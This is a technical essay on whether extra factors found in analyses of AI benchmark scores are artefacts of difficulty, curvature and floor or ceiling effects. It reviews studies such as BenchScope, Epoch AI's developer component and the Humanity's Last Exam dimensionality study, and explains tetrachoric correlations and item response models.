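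CritPt has a loading of 0.99, so the factor is almost identical to the CritPt score, and very few models may determine that score's correlations. If every model scored either zero or one fixed higher value, a skewness of 3.8 would mean that about 6% had the higher value, or five or six of the 96 configurations in the table. Some of those could be the same model under different reasoning settings. The floor effect may also persist as models improve, because the leaderboard's operator can choose harder questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists a hard subset of 40 of CritPt's 70 problems, though it may describe a later version of the test than the one in Zhu's table.

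Difficulty explains the first of the three factors less well. Terminal-Bench v2.1 and Terminal-Bench Hard both load heavily on it, at 1.01 and 0.82, as expected if it reflected skill at command-line work. GDPval and AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that penalises invented answers, load on it at 0.84 and 0.69. Neither is scored as a percentage, and Zhu describes their distributions as closer to symmetric, so a shared floor probably doesn't explain why they load on the same factor.

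### What happens when the scale changes

If curvature produces the extra factors, they should shrink when the analyst straightens the curves. Zhu tried this by converting the percentage scores to logits and, separately, by replacing them with ranks. The first of three factors accounts for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share on the original scale, 91.8% with logits and 94.5% with ranks. The combined share of the other two factors therefore falls from 25.5% to 8.2% with logits and 5.5% with ranks.

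Zhu ran these checks to test whether the dominant first factor was an artefact of the scale, and concluded that it was not. The same results also suggest that the scale produced much of what the other two factors contain, as we would expect if they were difficulty factors. But we have several reasons to be careful with this second conclusion.

The loadings that match skewness come from scores adjusted for release date, while the shares of 74.5%, 91.8% and 94.5% come from unadjusted scores. Zhu gives no loadings on the logit scale, so we can't see whether the CritPt factor in particular disappears there. Zhu acknowledges that the archived notebook lacks the calculation behind the 91.8%.

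The starting figure of 74.5% may also be too low. In the unadjusted scores, the three factors account for 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32 units of variance, or 10.45 in total. But the second eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is only 0.91, so no direction at right angles to the main one has more variance than that. The second factor can reach 2.34 because maximum likelihood estimation doesn't have to align factors with the directions of greatest variance. Some of the general variance has ended up in the second factor. If the factors did follow those directions, the second and third could account for at most about 1.8 units together, and the first factor's share would be at least about 83% before any change of scale. When Zhu kept only one row per model, the share rose to 90.2% with the original scores. So part of the increase to 91.8% may come from how the method divides the variance, not from straightening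 the curves.

Zhu also grouped the benchmarks by their rank correlations, which avoids this problem because rank correlations depend only on the order of the scores. Ten of the twelve benchmarks formed one block, including CritPt, Humanity's Last Exam and τ³-Banking. The other two, τ²-Bench, a test of tool use, and IFBench, a test of following instructions, branched off. This supports the view that the third factor depends on the scale, although this grouping also used scores without the date adjustment.

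The date adjustment could strengthen a difficulty factor. Zhu subtracted a straight-line trend over time from each benchmark's scores, which doesn't remove the opposite curves in the easy and hard benchmarks' scores. Suppose the five invented models that took an easy, a medium and a hard benchmark were released at equal intervals, in order of ability. Their scores on the easy and hard benchmarks correlate at 0.56 before the adjustment and at −0.91 after it, even though the models differ in only one ability. The effect in the real data must be much weaker, since the third factor still correlates at 0.67 with the first and 0.72 with the second. Zhu notes that the study did not try a curved adjustment for date.

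### Why extra factors help some predictors and hurt others

Zhu also tested the factors by leaving out one benchmark at a time and predicting each model's score on it from a summary of the other eleven. The summary was either a single average or three factor scores. With ridge regression, a form of linear regression, the three factor scores explained 80.8% of the variance on the four benchmarks of paid or practical work, while the average explained 77.1%. The factor scores also predicted better than the average on seven of the eight other benchmarks. Zhu takes this as evidence that the battery has structure that a single index does not capture.

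That structure need not be a second ability. A linear prediction from the average misses any curve in the relation between the average and the missing benchmark, and extra factors that contain the curvature help to correct for this. In the five invented models, a straight line fitted to the average of the standardised easy and medium scores explains 53% of the variance in the hard scores. Using the two scores separately raises this to 77%. A curve fitted to the average alone would predict the hard scores perfectly, so the improvement does not come from a second ability.

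Predictors built from decision trees can fit curves on their own, so they should gain little from the extra factors if those factors contain only curvature. Adding the factors lowered mean squared error by 0.037 with ridge regression but raised it by 0.23 with a random forest and by 0.18 with gradient boosting, on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of one.

The lack of a gain is consistent with curvature, but curvature doesn't explain why the errors grew. Zhu points out that the tree-based methods fitted worse to begin with and got worse when they had three inputs and only 96 models to learn from. This explains the larger errors well, and it would hold even if the extra factors were real abilities. A more informative test would give ridge regression the average and its square. If that removed the advantage of the three factors, curvature would be enough to explain that advantage.

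Zhu has a different explanation for why parallel analysis keeps one factor while the prediction test supports several. The second eigenvalue is well below the parallel analysis threshold, but the prediction test can detect an improvement of a few hundredths, so it can pick up a weak second dimension that parallel analysis rejects. This seems right, but it applies equally whether that dimension is an ability or a difficulty factor.

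### BenchScope and the number of dimensions in right-or-wrong data

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, worked mostly with results on individual tasks, where difficulty factors should be easiest to find. They covered 22 benchmarks and more than 8,400 model evaluations. For each benchmark they subtracted every task's pass rate, found the variances $v_1, v_2, \dots$ along the principal components, and combined them into a single number:

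$$\text{ED} = \frac{(v_1 + v_2 + \dots)^2}{v_1^2 + v_2^2 + \dots} .$$

This is the participation ratio, which Sha and Zhao call effective dimensionality. It is 1 if one component has all the variance and $K$ if $K$ components share it equally. The values ranged from 1.2 for GAIA, a test of general assistants, to 33.0 for a variant of BigCodeBench. BigCodeBench itself, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, had a value of 28.9.

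A single ability can produce a ratio well above 1. The ten invented models on a perfect scale have a ratio of 2.1. On a long perfect scale with evenly spread pass rates, the components' variances are in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which gives a ratio of 2.5. Noise raises the ratio further. Sha and Zhao generated artificial results from known numbers of abilities and found that the ratio was 1.5 to 8 times too high, with the largest errors when there were few abilities, so they treat it as an upper bound. The ratio of 7.9 for SWE-bench Verified could therefore come from very few abilities.

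Sha and Zhao also estimated the ratio from tetrachoric correlations, which correct for right-or-wrong scoring. The correction roughly halved the ratio, from 28.9 to about 16 for BigCodeBench and from 7.9 to about 4 for SWE-bench Verified. Right-or-wrong scoring therefore greatly inflates the apparent number of dimensions. But the halving doesn't mean that half the dimensions were difficulty factors, because tetrachoric correlations are higher than phi coefficients even between items of equal difficulty, and higher correlations alone would lower the ratio.

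Two further tests show that few of BigCodeBench's 29 nominal dimensions are dependable. When Sha and Zhao compared the components with those from shuffled data, only eight were larger than expected by chance, the eighth only just. They also split the models randomly into halves fifty times. The first component agreed well between halves (average correlation 0.86) and the second fairly well (0.69), but the correlations were below 0.5 from the third onwards. Neither test can rule out a difficulty factor, because such a factor is also larger than expected by chance and would reappear in both halves.

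Other results suggest that difficulty is not the main source of BigCodeBench's variety. Differences in difficulty, overlap in the software libraries used and solution length together explained only 10.6% of the variance in the correlations between tasks. Sha and Zhao attribute the rest to the logical structure of the tasks. Some of it must be sampling error, though, since with 153 models an individual correlation is uncertain by about 0.08, and the average size of the correlations is only 0.13. The second component also separates code-specialised models from general-purpose ones with high accuracy. This is hard to explain by difficulty unless the two kinds of model also fall in different parts of the ability range.

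### SWE-bench over time

Sha and Zhao tested whether changing pass rates could explain a drop in the participation ratio on SWE-bench Verified. The ratio fell by 28% as the average share of tasks that agents solved rose from 25% to 66%, which could mean that agents had become more alike. When Sha and Zhao looked only at the 70 of 500 tasks whose variance differed by less than 20% between early and late agents, the downward trend vanished. They concluded that the decline was partly a ceiling effect.

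This is the most direct check on floor and ceiling effects in any of these studies, but it does not hold difficulty constant. A task that 30% of early agents and 70% of late agents solve has the same variance in both groups, even though it has gone from hard to easy. The 70 tasks also seem unusual. Their participation ratio fluctuated between 13.6 and 18.2, about twice the value for the whole benchmark, even though there are far fewer of them. Results on these tasks may be mostly erratic, which would be enough to explain why they show no trend.

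Sha and Zhao found a similar decline among stronger models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of 4,576 models on six benchmarks. They consider this one genuine because it remained after they rescaled each benchmark to the same variance within each group of models. But a ceiling could still explain part of the decline, because rescaling doesn't straighten a curved relationship between benchmarks. The invented easy and hard benchmarks, for example, still correlate at 0.56 after rescaling.

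The second component of the SWE-bench results explains 7.3% of the variance and separates pre-2025 agents from later ones. If we pick one agent from each period at random, this component alone puts them in the right order 97% of the time. Sha and Zhao interpret this as a change, not captured by overall ability, in how agents navigate a code repository.

They report no test for an arch, although a generational component is an obvious place to check for one. In an arch, the weakest and strongest agents share one end, so a symmetric arch separates generations poorly. If the weaker five of the ten invented models were old and the stronger five new, the second factor would order a random pair correctly only half the time. An arch could reach 97% only if a handful of very weak old agents balanced a large group of strong new ones, with most of the old agents in the middle. The high accuracy therefore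 suggests a real difference between the generations, which could be in strategy, in the surrounding software or in how many of the repositories the models had seen in training. Plotting the component against the share of tasks solved would show whether the weakest old agents fall at the same end as the new ones.

The leaderboard data also include a result that a difficulty factor can't explain. Among 188 selected models, scores on MATH, a mathematics test, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, have a rank correlation of −0.64. If scores on both benchmarks rise with one ability, no floor or ceiling can make their expected scores correlate negatively. Something other than that one ability must separate these models, though it may not be another ability. Across all 4,576 models the correlation is about +0.5, and Sha and Zhao suspect that the selection of the 188 models or differences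 in training style produced the negative value.

*BenchScope* is a preprint, and some of its numbers need checking. It reports that the first component of SWE-bench Verified explains 34.4% of the variance in one place and 50.5% in another, and it gives the decline over time as 28% in the text and 17% in a figure caption. Several entries in its reference list still have placeholder identifiers.

### A component that separates developers

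A second dimension looks less like a difficulty factor when it separates models by developer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, describes such a dimension in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Its principal component analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and the second was borderline significant in a parallel analysis.

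The second component contrasts tests of computer use and other practical tasks, such as The Agent Company and OSWorld, with tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest are all from OpenAI. There is no reason to expect a difficulty factor to favour one developer. Epoch AI thinks the component reflects Anthropic's focus on coding agents and takes it as weak evidence that developers have to work on different abilities separately.

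Even so, the two lists of models don't rule out an arch. The five at the bottom include GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly weak model, and GPT-5, one of the strongest at the time. The Claude models at the top fall between those two in general capability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, which extends Epoch's scale of general capability, puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If the component were an arch, weak and strong models from Google, Meta and others should also be near the bottom. If it reflected Anthropic's priorities, Claude models should score higher on it than equally capable competitors. Testing this would require the scores of all the models, not just the five at each end.

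Whether curvature could have contributed also depends on the scale used in the component analysis. Epoch AI converted percentage scores to logits before estimating the missing ones from the five most similar models, but the description of the method does not specify whether the component analysis also used logits. If it did, the conversion would have removed most of the curvature. The estimated scores are another possible source of the pattern. A model's nearest neighbours often come from the same developer, so estimating its scores from theirs would copy their strengths and weaknesses and exaggerate the differences between developers.

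Epoch AI does account for curves in its capabilities index, which fits a logistic curve to each benchmark, as Ho and colleagues do. In *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, Epoch AI also warns that correlations are higher when a benchmark has few scores spread over many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. A wide range of release dates can therefore make the first component look larger.

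### Three factors, eight factors or one

Earlier and smaller studies reported more factors. Zhu reports that Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, using 29 language models and 27 tasks. According to Sha and Zhao, the three factors accounted for 82% of the variance. Kearns suspects that one of them, which Burnell and colleagues called "Comprehension", mostly reflects the models' size. Size is a different explanation from difficulty, but the two are related because a table that mixes small and large models probably covers a wide range of ability.

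To allow for curvature, Kearns analysed 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks and 4,395 models twice, once with the original scores and once after subtracting each task's chance rate and converting the result to a logit scale. He was testing whether model size belongs in the factor model, not looking for difficulty factors, but the second analysis removes much of what would cause them. According to Zhu, an ordinary factor analysis of these data gives a single factor with 72% of the shared variance. Adjusting for model size lowers the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

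*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest number of factors, with eight "skills" from 60 models and 44 tasks. It chose the number using Kaiser's rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above one, and a requirement that the factors explain at least 85% of the variance. Kaiser's rule is a particularly weak safeguard against spurious factors in a table of this shape, because pure noise with 60 rows and 44 columns would produce about 18 eigenvalues above one. The 85% requirement doesn't help, because a minimum for the variance explained can only increase the number of factors.

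Difficulty could explain some of the eight factors. The tasks with the highest loadings on the first factor, "General NLU" (natural-language understanding), are mostly older and easier, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing or whether a film review is positive. Two of the factor's tasks come from different fields, news and law, and Maimon and colleagues suggest that the tasks' "relative simplicity (and high model scores)" outweighs this difference in subject. This comes close to describing a difficulty factor, but they treat the factor as a skill.

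Chance explains their eighth factor, "Grad-level reasoning", at least as well as difficulty or the ability it is named for, given 60 models and so many factors. GPQA has the largest loading, at 0.68, which fits the hard end of the same contrast. But ARB, another test of advanced reasoning, loads at −0.33, which fits neither a difficulty factor nor the name.

Maimon and colleagues checked that the eight factors were stable. Removing 30% of the models rotated the factors by less than 14 degrees, and removing a single task rotated them by at most 2.4 degrees. This makes it less likely that a few models or a single task produced the structure. It isn't evidence against difficulty as the explanation, because easy tasks stay easy and hard tasks stay hard when 30% of the models are removed. Maimon and colleagues also rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1 and correctly noted that linear rescaling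 doesn't affect the correlations. Because the rescaling is linear, it also doesn't remove any curvature.

One tool in *From Benchmarks to Skills* could mislead people who design benchmarks. It rates a task as novel if the other tasks predict its scores poorly and the existing factors reproduce them poorly. It rated GPQA as one of the more novel tasks, and easy tasks such as classifying film reviews as redundant. A hard test of a familiar ability would also look novel on these criteria if most models scored near the floor. Maimon and colleagues do add that the novel tasks in their battery sharpen existing factors rather than create new ones.

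The studies differ in how they count factors and in what they do about the scale.

| Study | Scores analysed | Rule for the number of dimensions | Result | Relevant check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | benchmark scores | parallel analysis | one | first factor's share on logits and ranks |
| Sha and Zhao, for BigCodeBench | right-or-wrong tasks | comparison with shuffled data | eight | tetrachoric correlations |
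| Epoch AI | benchmark scores | parallel analysis | one, and one borderline | none reported |
| Kearns | task averages | scree plots | one dominant | logits corrected for guessing |
| Maimon and colleagues | task averages | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | eight | stability only |

The studies of averages that used parallel analysis found one clear dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* also used parallel analysis and found one. Maimon and colleagues found eight skills using a rule that keeps far more factors than parallel analysis does, although their 44 tasks may also be more varied than the other batteries. They have released their scores, so other researchers can run parallel analysis on them, first as they are and then on a logit scale, to see how many of the eight skills remain.

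## Do tetrachoric correlations remove the spurious factors?

Tetrachoric correlations remove difficulty factors completely if the models' hidden performance is normally distributed and the sample of models is very large, but AI researchers can rarely count on either condition. Wherry and Gaylord recommended them for every factor analysis of right-or-wrong items. These correlations were the usual choice for decades, "despite known shortcomings", as *Recent Developments in the Factor Analysis of Categorical Variables* (1985) puts it.

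### How the estimate works

The method assumes the earlier model of noisy items, in which an AI model passes an item if its normally distributed hidden performance exceeds a threshold. The analyst sees only passes and failures and works backwards from them in two steps.

The analyst first calculates each item's threshold from its pass rate, so a pass rate of 10% gives a threshold of 1.28. The analyst then finds the correlation $r$ between the hidden performances that reproduces the two-by-two table of passes and failures. Once the thresholds are known, the share of models that pass both items determines the rest of the table. This share increases with $r$, so only one value of $r$ fits.

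Suppose 300 models take two items. Of these, 100 pass both, 100 fail both, 50 pass only the first and 50 pass only the second. Both pass rates are 0.5, and phi is 0.33. When both thresholds are zero, the normal distribution implies that the share passing both items is

$$p_{12} = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin r}{2\pi},$$

and solving for $r$ gives

$$r = \sin\!\left(\frac{\pi\phi}{2}\right).$$

A phi of 0.33 therefore corresponds to a tetrachoric correlation of 0.50. There is no such short formula for other pass rates, so a computer finds $r$ numerically. If the hidden correlation is still 0.50 but the pass rates are 0.9 and 0.1, phi is only about 0.10, just under its maximum of 0.11 for those pass rates, while the tetrachoric correlation is still 0.50.

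This is enough to remove the difficulty factor from the nine noisy items in the earlier calculation, which had pass rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and a hidden correlation of 0.64. The phi coefficients had a second eigenvalue of 1.38. The tetrachoric correlations are all 0.64, so the first eigenvalue is 6.12 and the other eight are 0.36 each.

Polychoric correlations extend the method to items with more than two ordered grades, such as no credit, partial credit and full credit. Three grades require two thresholds, which the analyst estimates from the cumulative share of models at each grade. The usual procedure, due to Olsson, fixes these thresholds first and then estimates the correlation by maximum likelihood (Debelak and Tran, 2016, *Comparing the Effects of Different Smoothing Algorithms on the Assessment of Dimensionality*).

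### Empty cells

When two items have pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the tetrachoric estimate depends on how many models fail the easy item and pass the hard one. About 7 models in 10,000 do this if the hidden correlation is 0.50, compared with 100 in 10,000 if the items are unrelated. A sample of 29 models would contain 0.02 such models on average in the first case and 0.29 in the second, so it will usually contain none either way.

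When no model passes the hard item and fails the easy one, the best-fitting correlation is exactly 1. About two thirds of samples of 29 models would give this estimate even if the two items were unrelated. For two hard items, the estimate can instead be far too low. If 10% of models pass each item and the hidden correlation is 0.50, about 30% of samples of 29 will include models that pass each item but none that passes both, which gives an estimate of −1.

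Larger samples reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Tucker, Humphreys and Roznowski (1986), in *Comparative Accuracy of Five Indices of Dimensionality of Binary Items*, note that correlations of 1 occur even in samples of reasonable size when a very easy item is paired with a very hard one.

Software often replaces the zero in an empty cell with a small number. Personality Project's *tetrachoric {psych}*, the documentation for a widely used R function, gives 0.5 as the replacement. Suppose that 27 of 30 models pass an easy item, three pass a hard one, and those three also pass the easy one. No model passes only the hard item, so that cell is empty and the uncorrected estimate is 1. Replacing the zero with 0.5 changes the estimate to about −0.08, because 0.5 is more than the 0.3 models (1% of 30) expected in that cell if the items were unrelated.

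*Revisiting Savalei's (2011) Research on Remediating Zero-Frequency Cells in Estimating Polychoric Correlations* tested this kind of correction in simulations. For severely skewed right-or-wrong data, it recommends adding 0.5 to an empty cell only when both items are skewed in the same direction and the analyst expects a strong correlation. An easy item and a hard item are skewed in opposite directions, so the recommendation doesn't cover such pairs, which matter most for a difficulty factor.

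The R function gives a warning and deletes items that every model passes or every model fails, because they have no finite threshold. On a very hard benchmark, these may be the questions researchers most want to know about.

### Matrices that no data could produce

The analyst estimates each tetrachoric correlation from its own pair of items, so the estimates can be inconsistent with one another. If two items each correlate at 0.9 with a third, they must correlate at 0.62 or more with each other, but separate estimates could still give 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The eigenvalues of that matrix are 2.38, 0.80 and −0.18. As with the rescaled phi coefficients, the negative eigenvalue cannot be a variance, and it inflates the others because all three must add up to three. Such a matrix is not positive definite, and its eigenvalues no longer show how much variance each factor explains.

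Smoothing algorithms replace the matrix with a similar one that real data could produce. In Knol and Berger's method, the analyst raises every eigenvalue below a small minimum to that minimum, rebuilds the matrix and rescales it so that each item's correlation with itself is 1 again. With a minimum of 0.1, the value Debelak and Tran used, the three correlations become 0.73, 0.73 and 0.25. Higham's method computes the valid matrix with the smallest total squared change, while Bentler and Yuan's method shrinks the correlations of the items that make the matrix invalid.

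None of these methods can identify which original estimate was wrong. In the example, the true values could be 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, in which case smoothing would have moved the two correct correlations much further than the faulty one. Smoothing still helps a little on average. Debelak and Tran simulated 360 types of data in an earlier study, *Principal Component Analysis of Smoothed Tetrachoric Correlation Matrices*, and found that smoothing generally improved the assessment of dimensionality. In their 2016 study, it raised the share of correct factor counts from 89.1% to between 90.3% and 91.5%, depending on the method.

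### Guessing and generations of models

More data would not solve the remaining problems, because they come from the assumptions. One problem is guessing, which distorted the tetrachoric correlations in the pitch-test example. In *Binary data and factor analysis*, a reply on the forum of the statistics program Mplus, bmuthen (2000) warns that guessing rates can be quite high even with four answer options. If the same 10% of models can solve two hard items and the rest guess among four options, the tetrachoric correlation between the items falls from 1 to 0.37.

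Normality is a doubtful assumption for AI models, which come in families and generations. Suppose half the models in a table are old and half are new, and all models of the same generation are equally able. Old models pass each easy item 80% of the time and never pass a hard one. New models always pass the easy items and pass each hard one 20% of the time. The overall pass rates are again 0.9 for easy items and 0.1 for hard ones, and there is one ability with two levels.

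Phi is 0.11 for every pair of items, and one factor with loadings of 0.33 reproduces the whole table. The tetrachoric correlation is 0.26 between two easy items or two hard ones, but 1 between an easy item and a hard one, because no model fails the easy item and passes the hard one. With three items of each kind, the tetrachoric matrix has an eigenvalue of −1.47, and collecting more models does not fix this. Phi correctly yields one factor here only because there are two levels of ability. With three or more, the item curves can be nonlinear, and phi can produce a difficulty factor again.

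### Phi against tetrachoric correlations in simulations

Several teams have tested the two coefficients on artificial data with a known number of factors. Tucker and colleagues simulated tests of 20 to 60 right-or-wrong items, with one to five factors and 125 or 500 test-takers. In half the conditions, the items varied widely in difficulty, with pass rates mostly between about 18% and 76% before guessing. In the other half, most pass rates were between about 42% and 67%.

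One of their measures took the eigenvalues of the tetrachoric correlations and divided the drop from the first to the second by the average of the next two drops, which should give a large number if there is only one factor. Tucker and colleagues then counted how many one-factor samples had values in the range of the multi-factor samples, and the reverse. With a narrow spread of difficulty there were 154 overlaps out of a possible 2,560. With a wide spread there were 1,859. Tetrachoric correlations therefore failed when difficulty varied widely, which is when analysts need a replacement for phi, though they worked well when the spread was narrow and phi does little harm.

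Tucker and colleagues attribute the failure to sampling error, which they call "huge" for very easy and very hard items. Guessing by their simulated test-takers may also have contributed.

Another of their measures used phi coefficients and exploited the difficulty factor by checking whether the second factor contrasted easy items with hard ones. It treated exceptions as signs of a further ability. This measure had 733 overlaps when item difficulty varied widely and 1,591 when it varied narrowly. It depends on difficulty and content being unrelated, a condition that fails when researchers add hard items that test a new skill to an easy battery.

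A follow-up by Roznowski, Tucker and Humphreys (1991), *Three approaches to determining the dimensionality of binary items*, computed the eigenvalue measure from phi correlations, tetrachoric correlations and covariances. None was accurate enough except under the most favourable conditions, but covariances did better than tetrachoric correlations. A likely reason is that items with extreme pass rates have small variances, so they carry little weight in a covariance analysis, whereas a tetrachoric analysis gives its least reliable items the same weight as the others.

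Debelak and Tran's results look more favourable to the ordinary Pearson correlation, which equals phi when items are scored right or wrong. They simulated 28,800 data sets with one or three main factors, 5 to 45 items, two to four answer categories, and 200, 500 or 1,000 respondents, and applied four versions of parallel analysis to each. Pearson correlations gave the correct number of factors 91.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for polychoric correlations with the best smoothing method. With the most accurate version, Pearson correlations were correct 99.8% of the time and polychoric correlations 99.3%.

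These results don't contradict the theory of difficulty factors, because all the items in a given data set had the same distribution of answers. In the right-or-wrong conditions, either each item was passed by half the respondents, or every item had the same uneven split. The items were therefore equally difficult, so differences in difficulty couldn't produce a factor when phi was used. The loadings on the main factors were also equal. Without the small disturbances that Debelak and Tran added in some conditions, every pair of items from one factor had the same phi, and a single factor could reproduce those values exactly.

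Other studies that Debelak and Tran review support using polychoric correlations. Garrido and colleagues found parallel analysis of Pearson correlations inaccurate when answers were highly skewed. Timmerman and Lorenzo-Seva found polychoric correlations more accurate whenever the computation succeeded, but it failed too often for them to recommend the method in general.

In theory, with unlimited data, the tetrachoric correlation is exact and phi is distorted. In a finite sample, the tetrachoric correlation is also noisy, so the analyst has to weigh that noise against phi's distortion. With a thousand people and moderately hard items, the noise is small and the tetrachoric correlation is worth using. Tables of AI results tend to have few rows and items of very unequal difficulty, so both the noise and the distortion are large.

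### Humanity's Last Exam: 29 models and 428 questions

Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, encountered this problem when they studied whether the eight subjects in Humanity's Last Exam measure separate abilities. The exam has 2,500 expert-written questions, which its builders screened against the models of the time. The study kept the 29 models with answers to at least 95% of the 513 text-only multiple-choice questions. It then dropped the 85 questions that all 29 models got wrong, which left 428.

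They had planned to use confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether a structure the analyst specifies in advance fits the correlations. But the tetrachoric matrix was not positive definite and some of its columns were redundant, so any measure of fit would have been invalid.

This is unsurprising, because Sharma and colleagues estimated 91,378 different correlations among 428 items from 12,412 right-or-wrong results. On average, about five of the 29 models passed each question. If five models passed each of two unrelated questions, there would be a 36% chance that no model passed both, and the estimated correlation would then be −1.

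Sharma and colleagues replaced the factor analysis with four statistics that don't require a valid tetrachoric matrix:

- They treated each question as a point described by its 29 results, and measured how much of the variance in the first three principal components the subject labels explained.
- They subtracted the correlations that a general factor would imply, and compared what was left within subjects and between subjects.
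- They estimated each model's ability separately in the four largest subjects, and correlated these estimates with its overall ability.
- They correlated the models' accuracies in each pair of subjects.

To interpret the results, they simulated 29 models answering 428 questions, first with one ability and then with two or three that correlated to varying degrees. The last column of the table shows how often each statistic detected separate abilities that correlated at 0.8.

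| Statistic | Real data | Average with one ability | Detection rate at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by subject | 3.5% | 3.1% | 79% |
| Within-subject excess (standardised difference) | 0.016 | 0.006 | 55–72% |
| Lowest correlation of subject ability with overall ability | 0.81 | 0.82 | 17–21% |
| Median correlation between subject accuracies | 0.43 | 0.68 | 26–31% |

The first three values are about what a single ability would produce. The simulation matters most for the third, a correlation of 0.81, which is what one ability gives on average with so few models. Without the simulation, that value could be mistaken for evidence of partly separate abilities, or of nearly identical ones.

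On the fourth statistic, the real data had a median correlation of 0.43, which would be typical of abilities that correlate at 0.5 or 0.6. Only 0.6% of the one-ability simulations had a median that low. But the first statistic detected abilities that distinct in practically every simulation that included them, and it didn't detect any in the real data. Sharma and colleagues conclude that one general factor dominates, that separate subject abilities correlating at 0.8 or less are unlikely, and that they can't rule out abilities correlating at 0.9. They interpret the fourth result as a sign that models' rankings shift somewhat from subject to subject.

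The simulation leaves out guessing. Blind guessing on a question with five options succeeds 20% of the time, and the models' average accuracy was 17%, so many of their correct answers may be luck. The simulated data did closely match the real data in reliability, which is somewhat reassuring.

The study also provides little evidence about difficulty factors. Average accuracy ranged only from 13% in engineering to 19% in the humanities and social sciences, so easy and hard questions occur in every subject. A factor that separated easy questions from hard ones would cut across subjects, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics would miss it. They have good evidence against large subject-specific abilities, but that does not show that the questions measure one thing.

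In an earlier version of the paper, Sharma and colleagues relied mainly on a coefficient called hierarchical omega, which was 0.998. They took this to mean that a single factor explained 99.8% of the common variance. The newer version rightly drops the coefficient. They had calculated it from a model with only one ability, using a formula that has no term for a second. With 428 items, the formula gives 0.98 even if every item loads at only 0.3.

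### What tens of models can support

If two items are unrelated and half of $N$ models pass each, the standard error of their tetrachoric correlation is roughly $1.57/\sqrt{N}$. If each pass rate is 0.9 or 0.1, it is roughly $2.92/\sqrt{N}$. With 29 models, the standard errors are roughly 0.29 and 0.54, and a correlation can be at most 1. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 250 models in the first case and 850 in the second. Adding questions doesn't reduce the error of any single correlation.

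Tens of models can still support broader comparisons. The first statistic in the Humanity's Last Exam study could tell fairly similar abilities apart with 29 models because it pooled hundreds of questions into groups fixed in advance. Pooling has limits because every result depends on the same 29 models, and related models may share strengths and weaknesses. An analyst can also factor-analyze a few subject averages instead of hundreds of questions, but the averages again have the curved relation to ability that tetrachoric correlations were meant to remove.

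Larger tables of AI results also have too few models for the method. With the 153 models that *BenchScope* used for BigCodeBench, the standard error of a tetrachoric correlation is about 0.13 for items of medium difficulty and 0.24 for items that 10% or 90% of models pass. Noise this large creates spurious dimensions, so the estimate of about 16 dimensions after the tetrachoric correction is probably still too high.

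## Do item response models and transformed scores remove them?

Item response models can remove difficulty factors because they give each item a curved relation to ability, so the analysis needs no extra factor for the curvature. This is reliable only if the curve has the right shape and the table includes enough AI models to estimate it. Transforming benchmark percentages also straightens the curves, but it uses less information and works less well near 0% and 100%.

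### A curve for each item

The two-parameter model gives the probability that an AI model with ability $\theta$ passes an item:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}} .$$

The difficulty $b$ is the ability at which a model passes half the time. The discrimination $a$ sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. With $a = 1$, a model one unit above the item's difficulty passes 73% of the time, and a model one unit below passes 27%.

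Difficulty needs no factor here, as the log odds of passing show:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a\theta - ab .$$

The first term varies from model to model, while the second is a constant for the item. A constant can't make two items correlate, so an item's difficulty doesn't add a dimension, however hard the item is. A linear factor analysis also has a constant for each item, but it fits straight lines and so misses the curvature that produces difficulty factors.

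Two more parameters allow for guessing and for items that even the best models sometimes fail. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, use the full four-parameter version:

$$P = c + \frac{d-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}} .$$

The floor $c$ would be 0.25 for blind guessing among four options. The upper limit $d$ is the highest pass rate possible at any level of ability. Setting $d$ to 1 gives the three-parameter model, and also setting $c$ to 0 gives the two-parameter model.

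The multidimensional form replaces the single ability with several:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 + \dots + a_k\theta_k - \delta .$$

Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, and difficulty is still only a constant, $\delta$. If items differ in difficulty but depend on one ability, and their curves really are logistic, no second ability is needed to explain the correlations between them.

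### From discriminations to loadings

The discriminations contain the same information as factor loadings. In the earlier model of noisy items, a model passes if its hidden performance, $Lx$ plus noise, exceeds a threshold $h$. That is an item response model with a normal curve instead of a logistic one. Its discrimination is $L/\sqrt{1-L^2}$ and its difficulty is $h/L$, so

$$L = \frac{a}{\sqrt{1+a^2}} .$$

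This formula requires $a$ in normal-ogive units. A discrimination from a logistic model is about 1.7 times as large, so the analyst has to divide it by 1.7 first. A logistic discrimination of 1.7 corresponds to a loading of 0.71, but an analyst who forgot to divide would report 0.86.

The nine noisy items with pass rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 all had a loading of 0.8. In an item response model, they therefore all have a discrimination of 1.33, and their difficulties are −1.6, 0 and 1.6. Factor analysis of their phi coefficients produced a spurious second factor, but the item response model describes them with one ability.

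### Fitting whole answer patterns

An analyst could calculate these parameters from tetrachoric correlations, but would then inherit the empty cells and impossible matrices. Full-information item factor analysis avoids the matrix by working with each model's whole pattern of passes and failures. If $x_i$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the probability of a pattern is

$$\int \prod_i P_i(\theta)^{x_i}\,\bigl(1-P_i(\theta)\bigr)^{1-x_i}\, g(\theta)\, d\theta ,$$

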